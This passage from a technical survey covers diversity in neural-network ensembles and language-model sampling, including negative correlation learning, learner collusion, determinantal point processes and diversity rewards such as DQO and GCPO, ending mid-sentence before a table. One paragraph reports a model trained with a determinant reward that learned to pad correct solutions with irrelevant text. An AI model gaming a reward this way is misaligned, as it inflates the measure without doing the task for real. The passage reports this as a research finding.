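Brown and colleagues tested the method on three prediction tasks. The first used 506 examples of Boston house prices, and the second used 1,000 examples from an artificial formula with added noise. The third was to predict a measure of how each of 6,912 chemical compounds is taken up, and they compared these results with those of other methods on the same data.

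| Method | Squared error on test compounds |
|---|---|
| Negative correlation learning, 12 networks | 0.587 |
| Gaussian process | 0.601 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 0.658 |
| Independent training, 12 networks | 0.769 |

Negative correlation learning improved on independent training by about 24%. Its lead over the Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, was within the margin of error. The best setting was γ = 0.5, which equals a λ of 0.92 for 12 networks, so these networks did best when they were close to joint training.

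On the artificial formula, negative correlation learning also beat bagging and boosting, which trains each new component to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On the Boston house prices, bagging and boosting both did significantly better than negative correlation learning.

The gains were largest for big ensembles of very small networks. On the chemical data, six networks with two hidden units each did as well as six with twelve. On the Boston data, with five networks of 50 hidden units each, the method lowered the error only from 0.0319 to 0.0313, which is within the margin of error. Brown and colleagues recommended at least ten networks with two to five hidden units each, while noting that the right size depends on the task. Networks that small probably benefit more from joint training because they cannot fit the data alone.

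Researchers later adapted the method to deep networks. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) applied it to regression and argued that more varied components better cancel one another's errors on test data. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) extended it to classification. Its components share a backbone, the layers that extract features from the input, to save computation. No component can use information that those layers discard.

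### Joint training on ImageNet

Jeffares and colleagues compared independent and joint training for eight architectures on ImageNet. In both cases, they trained every network from scratch and averaged the networks' probabilities at test time. Independent training was more accurate for all eight architectures, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
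|---|---|---|
| 5 × ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 × ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 3 × DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 × SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| 3 × MobileViT | 61.29% | 54.69% |

Lee and colleagues found in 2015 that joint training did badly, and suggested that it gives every network the same gradient. This holds for gradients with respect to the networks' outputs when the ensemble averages raw scores, but Jeffares and colleagues show that these gradients differ when it averages probabilities, and joint training gave poor results there too. Abe and colleagues also found that joint training was worse, at about the same time as Jeffares.

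The excellent results that Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot reported for joint training are only an apparent exception. Their method averaged the networks' log-probabilities, and Webb and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this was really independent training. With cross-entropy, each network's loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so training on the average log-probability minimizes the average of the individual losses.

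### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure to learner collusion, in which components shift their outputs in opposite directions and so look diverse while their average stays the same. Suppose two components both predict 10 and the target is 10. If their predictions move to 5 and 15, the mean is still 10 and the ensemble's error is still zero, but the average individual squared error and the ambiguity both rise from 0 to 25.

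Independent training would pull both components back to 10. With a penalty of strength β, the loss for this pair is (1 − β) × 25.

| β | Both predict 10 | Predictions of 5 and 15 | Predictions of 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −2.5 | −10 |

At β = 1, all three pairs have the same loss, so the training signal does not favour the pair whose components are each right. At β = 1.1, the loss keeps falling as the components move further apart.

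The components here have learned the same thing and added opposite offsets to it, although an ambiguity of 25 would normally suggest that they had learned very different things. Averaging them does not correct an error in what they share, and the offsets have to cancel on new inputs as well. If the offsets are −5 and 5 on the training data but −5 and 7 on a new input, the ensemble is off by 1 even though the shared prediction is right. The components are also no longer redundant, because removing either one leaves the ensemble with an error of 5 on the training data.

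### Three tests for collusion

If this account is right, jointly trained ensembles should show three measurable symptoms. Jeffares and colleagues looked for them in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets, including one on weather forecasts and one on Facebook posts. They varied β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Colluding components should have far more diversity than the ensemble's error warrants. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply as β approached 1, where it was often much larger than the ensemble's squared error. In those cases, the individual predictions differed more from their mean than the mean differed from the target.

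The second symptom is diversity that comes from constant offsets. The researchers calculated how far each component's predictions were, on average, above or below the ensemble's, and subtracted that amount from each of the component's predictions. These offsets add up to zero, so removing them doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. The correction would remove all of the ambiguity in the example of 5 and 15, and it typically removed about half in the jointly trained ensembles. Some of the remainder may also be collusion, because the correction doesn't remove offsets that vary from input to input.

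Colluding components should also depend on one another. The researchers removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the components at random, 100 times for each ensemble. The error rose sharply when β was close to 1 and hardly at all when it was lower. This result matters most for anyone who wants redundancy, because a jointly trained ensemble can fail when it loses a few members.

These tests show that collusion happens, but they give weaker evidence about how much of the loss in accuracy it causes. On the Facebook data, diversity increased sharply and the test error barely changed, perhaps because nearly all the useful information was in a single measurement. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss, as the theory predicts, but they were also slower to fit the training data.

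Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random share of the components from each batch, so that no component could depend on another always being present. Diversity did fall, but accuracy did not improve, because each component trained on fewer batches and became weaker. Bagging is unhelpful for deep networks for the same reason.

### Partial joint training

The sharp rise near β = 1 suggests that a moderate β might let components cooperate without colluding. For squared error, Jeffares and colleagues show that partial joint training is equivalent to training each component separately on an altered target,

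y − α(f̄ − y), with β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)².

If the ensemble predicts 11 and the true target is 10, training in effect pushes every component towards a target below 10, to make up for the ensemble's error. With β = 0.75, α is 1 and the altered target is 9. With β = 0.99, α is 9 and the altered target is 1. As β approaches 1, the altered target falls without limit, which may explain why diversity grows so suddenly.

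ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were least accurate at β = 1. Ensembles of simpler image networks had their lowest test loss at values between 0 and 1, so some joint training helped them. Brown and colleagues' small networks for the chemical data also did best just short of joint training. Jeffares and colleagues considered partial joint training worth pursuing but recommended independent training as the first choice for deep ensembles.

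### A case where joint training succeeds

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the collusion explanation. They trained a network to identify which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing from magnetic recordings of the brain. A single recording is very noisy, so they averaged the network's raw scores over 100 recordings of the same sound. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the 39 sounds) was 64.1% when they computed the training loss on this average, and 11.3% when they trained the network on single recordings and averaged its probabilities only afterwards.

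Training on the averaged scores was the best of six methods in six of seven tests. In the seventh, where a person imagined saying digits, it reached 41.8%, compared with 52.6% for averaging after training.

Özdogan and colleagues argue from the ambiguity decomposition that collusion brings no free gain. If components move apart while their average stays the same, their individual losses rise by exactly as much as their diversity. Joint training therefore doesn't reward a move from 10 and 10 to 5 and 15, but it doesn't penalize one either, so components can drift apart if nothing else keeps them together.

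Their experiment also differs from an ensemble in that the same network processes all 100 recordings. It therefore cannot add a constant offset to one recording's scores and subtract it from another's, which rules out the simplest kind of collusion. The result still shows that joint training can produce very spread-out predictions that work on new data, so a wide spread is not enough to diagnose collusion.

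### Components that stop learning

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, propose a different cause. When an ensemble averages probabilities and trains on the cross-entropy of the result, each training example affects a component in proportion to

r_i = p_i / (sum of all components' p_j),

where p_i is the probability that component i gives to the correct answer. Lin and colleagues call this share the component's responsibility. Suppose one component gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The second needs far more correction, but its responsibility is only about 0.1%. It gets almost no training signal from the examples that it gets most wrong, which Lin and colleagues call responsibility starvation.

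To fix this, Lin and colleagues mix in a small share of the average individual loss. The combined loss is the same one that Jeffares and colleagues studied, but Lin and colleagues use β for the individual share, so their β = 0 is joint training and β = 1 is independent training. With M components, the weight on an example becomes (1 − β)r_i + β/M. In the example above, β = 0.1 raises the second component's weight from 0.1% to about 5%.

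They tested this on ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The ensembles used four language models and answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. In one jointly trained ensemble, one adapter had a responsibility below 1% on 75% of a benchmark's test questions. With β = 0.1, the combined answer had a lower loss on held-out questions than with joint training for all four language models, and a substantially lower loss for three. Starvation was milder in more capable language models, whose adapters gave the correct answers a reasonable probability from the start.

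Lin and colleagues conclude that joint training already fails at optimisation, before the ensemble is tested on new data. In one of their ensembles, joint training ended with a higher joint loss, even on the training questions, than training that included some individual loss. Collusion alone can't easily explain this, because it leaves the training loss unchanged.

Starvation cannot be the whole explanation, because it depends on averaging probabilities. If the ensemble averages raw scores or minimises squared error, every component's output receives the same signal. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training also did badly with averaged scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their three tests for collusion all used squared error. Joint training therefore seems to fail in at least two ways, and keeping some individual loss counteracts both.

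*Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) trains an ensemble of decoders, programs that correct transmission errors in messages, and assigns each message to the decoder that does best on it. A decoder that is not the best on any message in a batch receives no gradient from that batch. This starvation is an accepted side effect of the design. The method first adds a little random noise to each decoder's weights so that decoders with the same starting weights don't receive identical updates. This kind of training encourages decoders to specialise, so it offers less protection if one fails.

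### Diversity penalties in recent networks

Two other projects in 2026 added a diversity term directly and gained nothing from it. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) trains many small networks together inside a larger one. With a diversity term in the loss, accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing, apparently because the term kept some of the small networks from giving the right answer. Training them together produced diversity even without the term. Replacing the two networks with the highest training loss every 200 epochs did not improve the ensemble either, so even the weaker networks may have been useful.

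*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied negative correlation learning to language models. On text unlike the training data, these ensembles did not differ significantly from ensembles whose members had only random differences. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the paper suggests that the models may have come to disagree in trivial ways somewhere in that long list, so it also tried a version that counts only the top-ranked token.

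## Determinantal point processes and other repulsion methods

Negative correlation learning and joint training act on how far each component's answer is from the average, whereas a determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of items at once. The score is low if any item nearly repeats the others. Physicists introduced DPPs in 1975 to describe fermions, particles that can't share the same state. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) presented them to machine learning researchers as a way to choose varied search results or sentences. In a news summary example from *Machine Learning with Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza, Taskar and Gillenwater), choosing headlines by importance alone gives three about American surveillance, while also considering coverage brings in British, German and Dutch agencies.

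Papers on DPPs usually call the determinant a measure of diversity. It measures how dissimilar the items are in some chosen set of features. This differs from the sense of diversity used so far, which is how much combining the answers reduces the loss.

### The probability of a set

Suppose there are N items, and a table L gives the similarity of every pair. For a set S, let L_S be the part of the table that contains only the rows and columns of the items in S. A DPP gives S the probability

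P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I),

where det is the determinant and L + I is the table with 1 added to each diagonal entry. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_S) over all possible sets, so the probabilities add up to one. For two items, the determinant is

L_ii L_jj − L_ij²,

so a greater similarity between i and j lowers the score.

Suppose three items, A, B and C, each have a similarity of 1 to themselves. A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to C. The pair AB scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and AC scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

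| Set | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 15.7% |
| A, B or C alone | 1 each | 15.7% each |
| A and B | 0.19 | 3.0% |
| A and C | 0.99 | 15.6% |
| B and C | 0.99 | 15.6% |
| All three | 0.188 | 3.0% |

A and B each appear in 37% of the sets drawn from this distribution. If they appeared independently, 14% of sets would contain both, but only 6% do. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) gives the general rule that the probability of drawing a set that contains certain items is also a determinant, taken from a second table K. For two items it is K_ii K_jj − K_ij², which is never more than K_ii K_jj, the product of their separate probabilities. A DPP of this kind can therefore make two items repel each other but never attract.

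People often want a fixed number of items. A k-DPP allows only sets of size k and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, the pair AB has a probability of 9%, while AC and BC have 46% each.

### The determinant as a squared volume

Similarities often come from feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe each item. If every vector has length 1, the similarity of two items can be the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The two vectors span a parallelogram whose area is the sine of that angle. The square of this area is 1 minus the squared cosine, which is the determinant of the two items' similarity matrix. A and B are about 26 degrees apart, so their parallelogram is thin, with an area of 0.44 and a squared area of 0.19. A and C are about 84 degrees apart, so their parallelogram is almost a square.

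For three vectors, the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box they span, and the same holds in higher dimensions. Adding an item multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from its vector to the subspace spanned by the others. An item therefore reduces the score to zero if its vector is a linear combination of the others, even if it isn't a copy of any of them.

A determinantal point process gives zero probability to any set with more items than feature dimensions, because vectors in D dimensions cannot span a volume in more than D directions. Three vectors drawn on a sheet of paper, for example, always span a flat figure, so their determinant is zero however far apart they point. Similarly, if we describe each network by the fracture probabilities it predicts for only two X-rays, no set of three networks can have a positive score. Using predictions for 1,000 X-rays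 raises the limit to 1,000 networks.

Another remedy is a Gaussian similarity, which falls off with the squared distance between two items and in effect gives each distinct item its own direction. Some methods instead use det(L_S + I), which is never zero but penalizes repetition much less. It equals 3 for two identical items and 4 for two unrelated items, whereas det(L_S) equals 0 and 1.

### Quality and similarity

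A set of varied items may still be a bad set. Kulesza and Taskar therefore split each entry of L into the quality of the two items and their similarity. In the form that *Diversified Sampling for Batched Bayesian Optimization with Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) uses, a set's score is

(product of q_i² over the items) × det(similarities),

where q_i is the quality of item i. Geometrically, quality sets the length of each vector and similarity sets the angles. In the example, A and B keep a quality of 1 and the quality of C varies.

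| Quality of C | Score of A and B | Score of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

C is still a better partner for A than B is at half the quality. The two pairs tie when C's quality is about 0.44, and below that B is the better partner.

The balance depends on how the developer scales quality. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does not square it, so a quality of 0.4 would give AC a score of 0.40 and C would still win. The method also raises quality to the power 1/T, where T is adjustable. A smaller T makes differences in quality count more. The best T differed between tasks, so choosing it requires labeled examples or a target for how varied the set should be.

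### Drawing a set and finding the best set

A developer can draw a set at random from the DPP or look for the set with the highest score. Random draws with k = 2 sometimes return A and B together, and repeated draws return different sets. Maximising the score always returns AC or BC.

To draw an exact sample, a program usually starts by computing the eigenvectors of the N × N table. The time this takes grows in proportion to N³, so doubling the number of items makes it eight times as long. If the items have only D features and D is much smaller than N, the program can use a D × D table instead, and the time then grows only in proportion to N.

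Finding the best set is harder. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 items from 400, and the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Programs therefore usually build the set greedily, adding the item that raises the score most at each step. For a set of k items, the greedy set's determinant is known to be at least 1/(k!)² of the best one. This bound is 1/36 for three items but less than one part in ten trillion for ten, so the greedy method has to be justified by how well it works in practice.

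*D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) timed both approaches on artificial tables with 1,024 items in 32 groups. The greedy method, which takes one item from each group, took 2.3 milliseconds, while exact DPP sampling took 547.8 milliseconds. The greedy sets also had clearly higher scores. The sampled sets scored hardly better than sets chosen at random, which can happen because a DPP spreads its probability over a huge number of mediocre sets.

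### Selecting parts of a trained network

Mariet and Sra used DPPs in 2015 to shrink trained networks. They described each neuron in a layer by its outputs on the training examples, used a DPP to sample a varied subset of neurons, and removed the rest. They then adjusted the outgoing weights of the remaining neurons to compensate for the removed ones. For instance, if two neurons always have the same output and feed the next layer with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, removing one and giving the other a weight of 0.8 leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

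These neurons are not redundant components, because no single neuron produces its own answer to the task. The method also aims to reduce redundancy, by removing neurons that the others could replace.

The same procedure could choose a few networks from a large collection for an ensemble, but the determinant has an important fault here because it can treat positive and negative error correlations alike. If we use the error correlation ρ of two networks as their similarity, their determinant is 1 − ρ², which doesn't depend on the sign of ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the error variance of each network, so it is lower when ρ is negative.

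| Error correlation | Determinant | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.95σ² |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5σ² |
| −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.05σ² |

The determinant is highest when errors are uncorrelated, and it is as low for a pair whose errors nearly cancel as for a pair whose errors nearly coincide. This seldom matters for networks trained on one signal, because their errors are usually positively correlated. Still, a high determinant is not the same as a low ensemble error, even when we compute the determinant from the errors themselves.

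If a DPP used raw errors instead of correlations, it would select the least accurate networks, because larger errors produce longer error vectors, which span a larger volume. A developer therefore has to scale the error vectors to the same length and then add accuracy back as a separate quality term.

### Training networks to differ in their wrong answers

In 2019 Pang and colleagues used a determinant to train image classifiers together as an ensemble meant to resist adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. An image that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data, so an ordinary ensemble gives little protection.

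Pushing whole predictions apart would make some networks less accurate, so Pang and colleagues compared only how the networks divide probability among the wrong classes. They scaled each network's wrong-class probabilities to a vector of length 1 and rewarded the ensemble for a large determinant.

Suppose three networks each give a photograph of a wolf a 70% probability of being a wolf. If all three put the remaining 30% on "dog", their wrong-class vectors are identical and the determinant is 0. If one puts it on "dog", another on "fox" and the third on "coyote", the determinant is 1. The ensemble's loss is the same in both cases, because every network gives the correct class 70%, so the diversity is zero in both. The difference could matter after an attack. Suppose the altered image lowers "wolf" to 40% in every network and raises the wrong class it had given 30% to 60%. The first ensemble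 then answers "dog". The second averages 40% for "wolf" and 20% for each of the other classes, so it still answers "wolf".

The vectors have one entry for each wrong class, so on a task with ten classes, the determinant is always zero for more than nine networks. Because the vectors are scaled, a network that is 99.9999% sure of the correct class can still have any wrong-class vector, so training could increase the determinant through differences in probability too small to matter. Pang and colleagues added a second term that rewards a less confident average prediction, which keeps some probability on the wrong classes.

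They reported better resistance to several attacks with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated this method and twelve other published defences, in this case partly by running a standard attack for more steps than the original tests had used. The method is vulnerable because its training rewards different second choices on normal images, but an attacker who can compute the gradient of the whole ensemble can look for an alteration that moves all the networks towards one wrong class.

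### Populations of agents

Parker-Holder and colleagues applied determinants to reinforcement learning in 2020. They trained a population of agents on the same reward and described each agent by the actions it would take in a sample of situations. The training objective was the agents' total reward plus a weight times the determinant of the matrix of similarities between agents. They adjusted the weight during training according to which setting earned more reward.

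Diversity is measured with a determinant because simpler measures, such as average squared distance, can reward clusters. Suppose four agents have behaviour vectors of length 1. If two sit at one point and two at the opposite point, the squared distance is 4 for the four pairs across the gap and 0 for the two pairs within clusters, which averages 2.67. If all four are at right angles to one another, the squared distance is 2 for every pair. The average is therefore higher for the clusters, even though they contain only two kinds of behaviour. The determinant is 0 for the clusters and 1 for the four agents at right angles.

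Diversity helps with exploration here. Suppose the reward is behind a wall and agents that head straight for it get stuck. A population whose agents must behave differently from one another is more likely to include one that goes around. Once one agent has found the way, the others do not need to correct its mistakes. Combining their actions could do harm, since averaging a move to the left around the wall with a move to the right could send the agent straight into it.

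### Repulsive deep ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin returned to ordinary ensembles in 2021. They trained the networks at the same time and added a repulsive term to each update, without a determinant. For component i, with weights w_i, the update follows

−(gradient of its loss) − (sum over j of the gradient of k(w_i, w_j)) / (sum over j of k(w_i, w_j)),

where k is a similarity that decreases with distance. The first part lowers the loss, and the second moves the component away from others that are close to it.

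Suppose two components have one weight each and a loss of w²/2, so ordinary training moves both weights to 0. Their similarity is k = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the weights. With weights of a and −a, the loss pulls each towards 0 with strength a, and the repulsion pushes it away with strength 4ak/(1 + k). These balance when k = 1/3, with weights of about 0.52 and −0.52. If more data makes the pull twice as strong, the balance is at k = 1, so both weights return to 0. With a similarity function of this width, the components therefore differ only where the data constrain the weights weakly.

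D'Angelo and Fortuin showed that under ideal conditions, repulsive updates move an ensemble towards the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights implied by the data and the prior assumptions. Ordinary ensemble training searches for several sets of weights that each fit well, but nothing makes their spread match the real uncertainty. Randomised priors have a similar purpose to repulsion, but they create the differences between components before training, and the components never interact.

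The networks can repel one another in their weights or in their predictions. Repelling weights is a poor way to prevent shared mistakes, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights a lot without changing its predictions. Repelling predictions avoids this problem, but the developer must choose which inputs to compare them on. The networks should mostly agree on training images, and the unfamiliar images where differences would be most useful are often unavailable during training. Even a perfect Bayesian ensemble would share any systematic fault in its training labels.

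### Choosing among one language model's answers

Most recent work on DPPs concerns the answers of a single language model. If a user asks for ten answers to one question, the model generates each independently, and the answers often express the same idea in slightly different words. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, adds variety but eventually produces nonsense.

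*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* proposes PoolDPP, which first generates a large pool of answers and then selects a few. PoolDPP measures an answer's quality by the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. It measures similarity with an embedder, a separate network that maps texts with similar meanings to vectors pointing in similar directions. PoolDPP either draws a k-DPP sample from the pool or selects a set greedily.

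The main tests used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. On 50 open-ended prompts, with ten texts chosen from each pool of 400, greedy selection gave more varied sets than ordinary sampling, with almost no loss in quality. It also gave more varied sets than a simpler method that sorts the pool into ten clusters and takes the most probable text from each, though clustering gave slightly higher quality. Random DPP draws did worse than clustering at moderate levels of variety. Their advantage is that users can get different results by drawing again, since between 20% and 60% of the selected texts changed from one draw to the next.

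The paper checked whether variety leads to more correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It measured variety by the logarithm of the determinant, which is 0 for ten unrelated answers and falls further below 0 as they overlap more.

| Method, ten solutions per problem | Log-determinant | Problems with at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −20.0 | 92.5% |
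| PoolDPP, random draw | −15.8 | 91.5% |
| PoolDPP, greedy selection | −9.6 | 91.5% |

The selected solutions were far more varied, but they solved slightly fewer problems. The share of solutions that were correct fell from 68.2% with ordinary sampling to 50.2% with greedy selection. That is a serious loss for majority voting, where each solution counts as a vote.

D5P4 selects earlier, while the answers are still incomplete. It works with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in words throughout it over repeated passes. At each pass, D5P4 creates several continuations of every unfinished answer, then greedily selects a varied set with one continuation of each answer. On GSM8K, Lys and colleagues kept 4 answers out of 16 candidates and compared methods with equal compute. They tried two rules for choosing which words to reconsider between passes, one based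 on the model's confidence and one random.

| Method | At least one of four correct, confidence rule | At least one of four correct, random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 54.5% | 69.4% |
| Keeping the highest-scoring candidates | 56.3% | 68.3% |
| Diverse beam search | 58.2% | 71.2% |
| D5P4 | 59.3% | 72.2% |

Average accuracy was about the same for all the search methods, so variety brought in more correct answers here. Most of the gain over independent answers came from searching for varied answers, rather than from using a determinant to do it. Diverse beam search, which penalises similar answers without a determinant, was only about one percentage point behind the determinantal method.

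### Training one model to vary its answers

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, put the determinant into the training reward, whereas selection leaves the language model unchanged. Their method, DQO, generates several answers to each prompt, usually four, sums their rewards, and adds α log det(L + I), where α sets the weight given to diversity.

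One small test used a model trained to recommend a city to visit. With only the usual reward, the model kept recommending the same city. Adding the average distance between answers to the reward led to two large cities dominating, as in the example of the clustered agents. With the determinant instead, the recommendations covered the largest number of cities of the three.

They also compared DQO with training on reward alone and training with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in word choice. A separate reward model scored the answers on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The GSM8K figures are percentages of problems solved.

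| Training | Dolly, one answer | Dolly, best of ten | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO improved the best of ten answers on both tasks without much effect on single answers. But the simpler entropy bonus did better on the mathematics problems, so the determinant is not always worth its extra complexity.

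A model can also raise the determinant without making its solutions more varied. When the only other reward was for a correct final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart. Learner collusion is similar, in that components raise a measure of variety by adding differences that don't help with the task. Chen and colleagues avoided this padding with a reward model that judges the whole response, but they count relying on one as a limitation, because many developers train reasoning models only on whether the answer is correct.

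*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GCPO, a method that gives no credit for variety among wrong answers. It multiplies each solution's embedding by its reward, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not, so wrong solutions add no volume. It then divides the total reward among the correct solutions according to how much each adds to the log-determinant, averaged over every order in which they could join the set.

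Suppose three of eight solutions are correct, two of them are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The total reward is 3. With the method's scale setting at 1, the identical pair contributes log 3 and the third solution contributes log 2. Rescaling these contributions to sum to 3 gives each of the identical solutions 0.92 and the third 1.16. The five wrong solutions receive nothing, however unusual they are.

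On five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved an average of 46.9% of problems when trained with GCPO, 44.4% with DQO and 39.3% with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only correctness. Two of the benchmarks are contests with 30 problems each, and GRPO's scores on them correspond to exactly 11 and 10 problems solved, so chance may explain part of the gap between the methods.

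Tying variety to correctness improved the method's results more than the determinant did. Removing the determinant lowered accuracy on one attempt from 49.0% to 47.0%, and the share of problems solved in 16 attempts from 66.5% to 62.8%. Removing the rule that only correct solutions count lowered the two figures to 43.6% and 60.7%, although a language model still judged the solutions to be nearly as varied.

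*Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag, 2025) uses a related reward to train a language model that writes prompts for video generators. The reward is higher when a prompt adds something new to a reference set, such as a different camera movement. A second reward keeps the prompt close to what the user asked for.

### Many answers, one component

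Ten varied answers from one language model come from the same weights and training, so they are not ten redundant components. If the model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, it can describe the treaty in ten styles and give the wrong year in all of them. The answers' embeddings may point in very different directions, making the determinant large, but comparing the answers does not reveal the mistake.

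With ordinary sampling on GSM8K, the model fails repeatedly on the same problems, much as separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Overall, 68.2% of its solutions were correct. If failures were independent and all problems equally hard, ten attempts would all fail on about 0.001% of problems, but all ten failed on 7.5%.

Repeated answers can still correct chance errors, such as an arithmetic mistake the model makes in one attempt and not the next. They don't help with errors the model makes consistently, or when the model is faulty or unavailable.

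### What counts as different

The similarity measure determines which differences count in a DPP. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* illustrates this with programs that sort a list. An embedder trained on code can place different sorting algorithms far apart and several versions of the same algorithm close together. An embedder that responded mainly to variable names could do the reverse, and the DPP would then select several copies of one algorithm with different variable names.

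The paper found that MiniLM, a small general-purpose embedder, blurred distinctions between chains of mathematical reasoning that a larger embedder can detect, and that the embedders only weakly separated correct chains from incorrect ones. GCPO uses MiniLM to judge whether two mathematical solutions are different, so some of the variety it rewards may be only differences in wording.

Two nearly identical texts can also mean different things. In one test, the model had to turn ambiguous requests into database queries. The request "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can mean that the managers are in New York or that the employees are. The two queries differ in little more than whose office they check, yet they return different people. A useful similarity measure would have to give that small change a lot of weight and ignore much bigger changes in layout.

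### Answers missing from the pool

In the same test, selection was limited by what the model generated. People had listed the valid readings of each request, and PoolDPP chose three queries from a pool of 200. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings. PoolDPP recovered 52% to 53% of the readings in the pools, or about 22% of all valid readings. Perfect selection could have roughly doubled that result, but more than half of the valid readings would still have been missing because the model never produced them.

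Selecting for variety during generation, or training on varied answers, can change which candidates enter the pool. D5P4 builds each new round of candidates from the varied set it just chose, and GCPO makes rare correct solutions more common. But GCPO can only reward solutions that the model already sometimes produces. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

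Ensembles of networks have the same limit. If all 50 of a hospital's networks have learned to miss the hairline fracture that the doctors missed, a DPP can choose the five networks that differ most in their other answers, but all five will still miss it.

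## When more diversity helps and when it hurts

Rewarding diversity has had mixed results. Negative correlation learning improved ensembles of very small networks, while joint training made large image classifiers less accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether network size explains the difference.

### 574 ensembles

They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with the loss

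average individual loss + γ × diversity measure.

At γ = 0 the networks train independently. A negative γ rewards diversity, and a positive γ penalises it. The experiments used four measures of diversity. The first was diversity in the usual sense, for which γ = −1 would be joint training. The second was based on the variance of the probabilities that the networks gave to the correct class. The third and fourth used the networks' full lists of class probabilities. The third measured the distance between each network's list and the average of the others, and the fourth measured how much more uncertain the averaged list was than the individual ones.

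Each ensemble had four networks of one architecture, or three on ImageNet, and averaged their probabilities. The small architectures were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet. In the table, an ensemble counts as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from that of ordinary ensembles by more than two standard errors.

| | Better | No clear change | Worse |
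|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity rewarded | 63 | 11 | 12 |
| Large networks, diversity rewarded | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Small networks, diversity penalised | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Large networks, diversity penalised | 37 | 78 | 40 |

Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles and worsened 61% of the 134 large-network ones. Another tally in the same paper gives 66 improvements among 85 small-network ensembles. Penalising diversity usually hurt small networks, but about three quarters of the large-network ensembles did at least as well as before.

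Rewarding each of the four diversity measures worsened at least half of the large-network ensembles. Results for small networks depended more on the measure. Rewarding variance improved all 20 small-network ensembles, while rewarding distance from the average of the other members improved 10 of 23 and worsened 11. The percentages depend on which values of γ the researchers tried, since the same architecture appears many times with different values.

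On ImageNet they trained only a few ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, using the usual definition of diversity.

| γ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 70.16% |
| −0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0 | 71.49% |
| 0.1 | 71.37% |

The strongest reward reduced performance by 1.3 percentage points. The other differences are small, and there were too few runs to estimate how much of them is due to chance.

### Why spreading confident answers does harm

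Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to diversity rewards changing answers that are already confident and correct. Suppose three networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, so the ensemble's loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02. If a diversity reward lowers one network's probability to 0.50, the average falls to 0.82 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.20. The other two networks can't compensate, because each would have to assign a probability of 1.22 to keep the average at 0.98.

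A wrong answer leaves more room for improvement. In the table below, one network's probability for the correct class either falls by 0.48 from a confident correct answer or rises by 0.48 from a wrong one.

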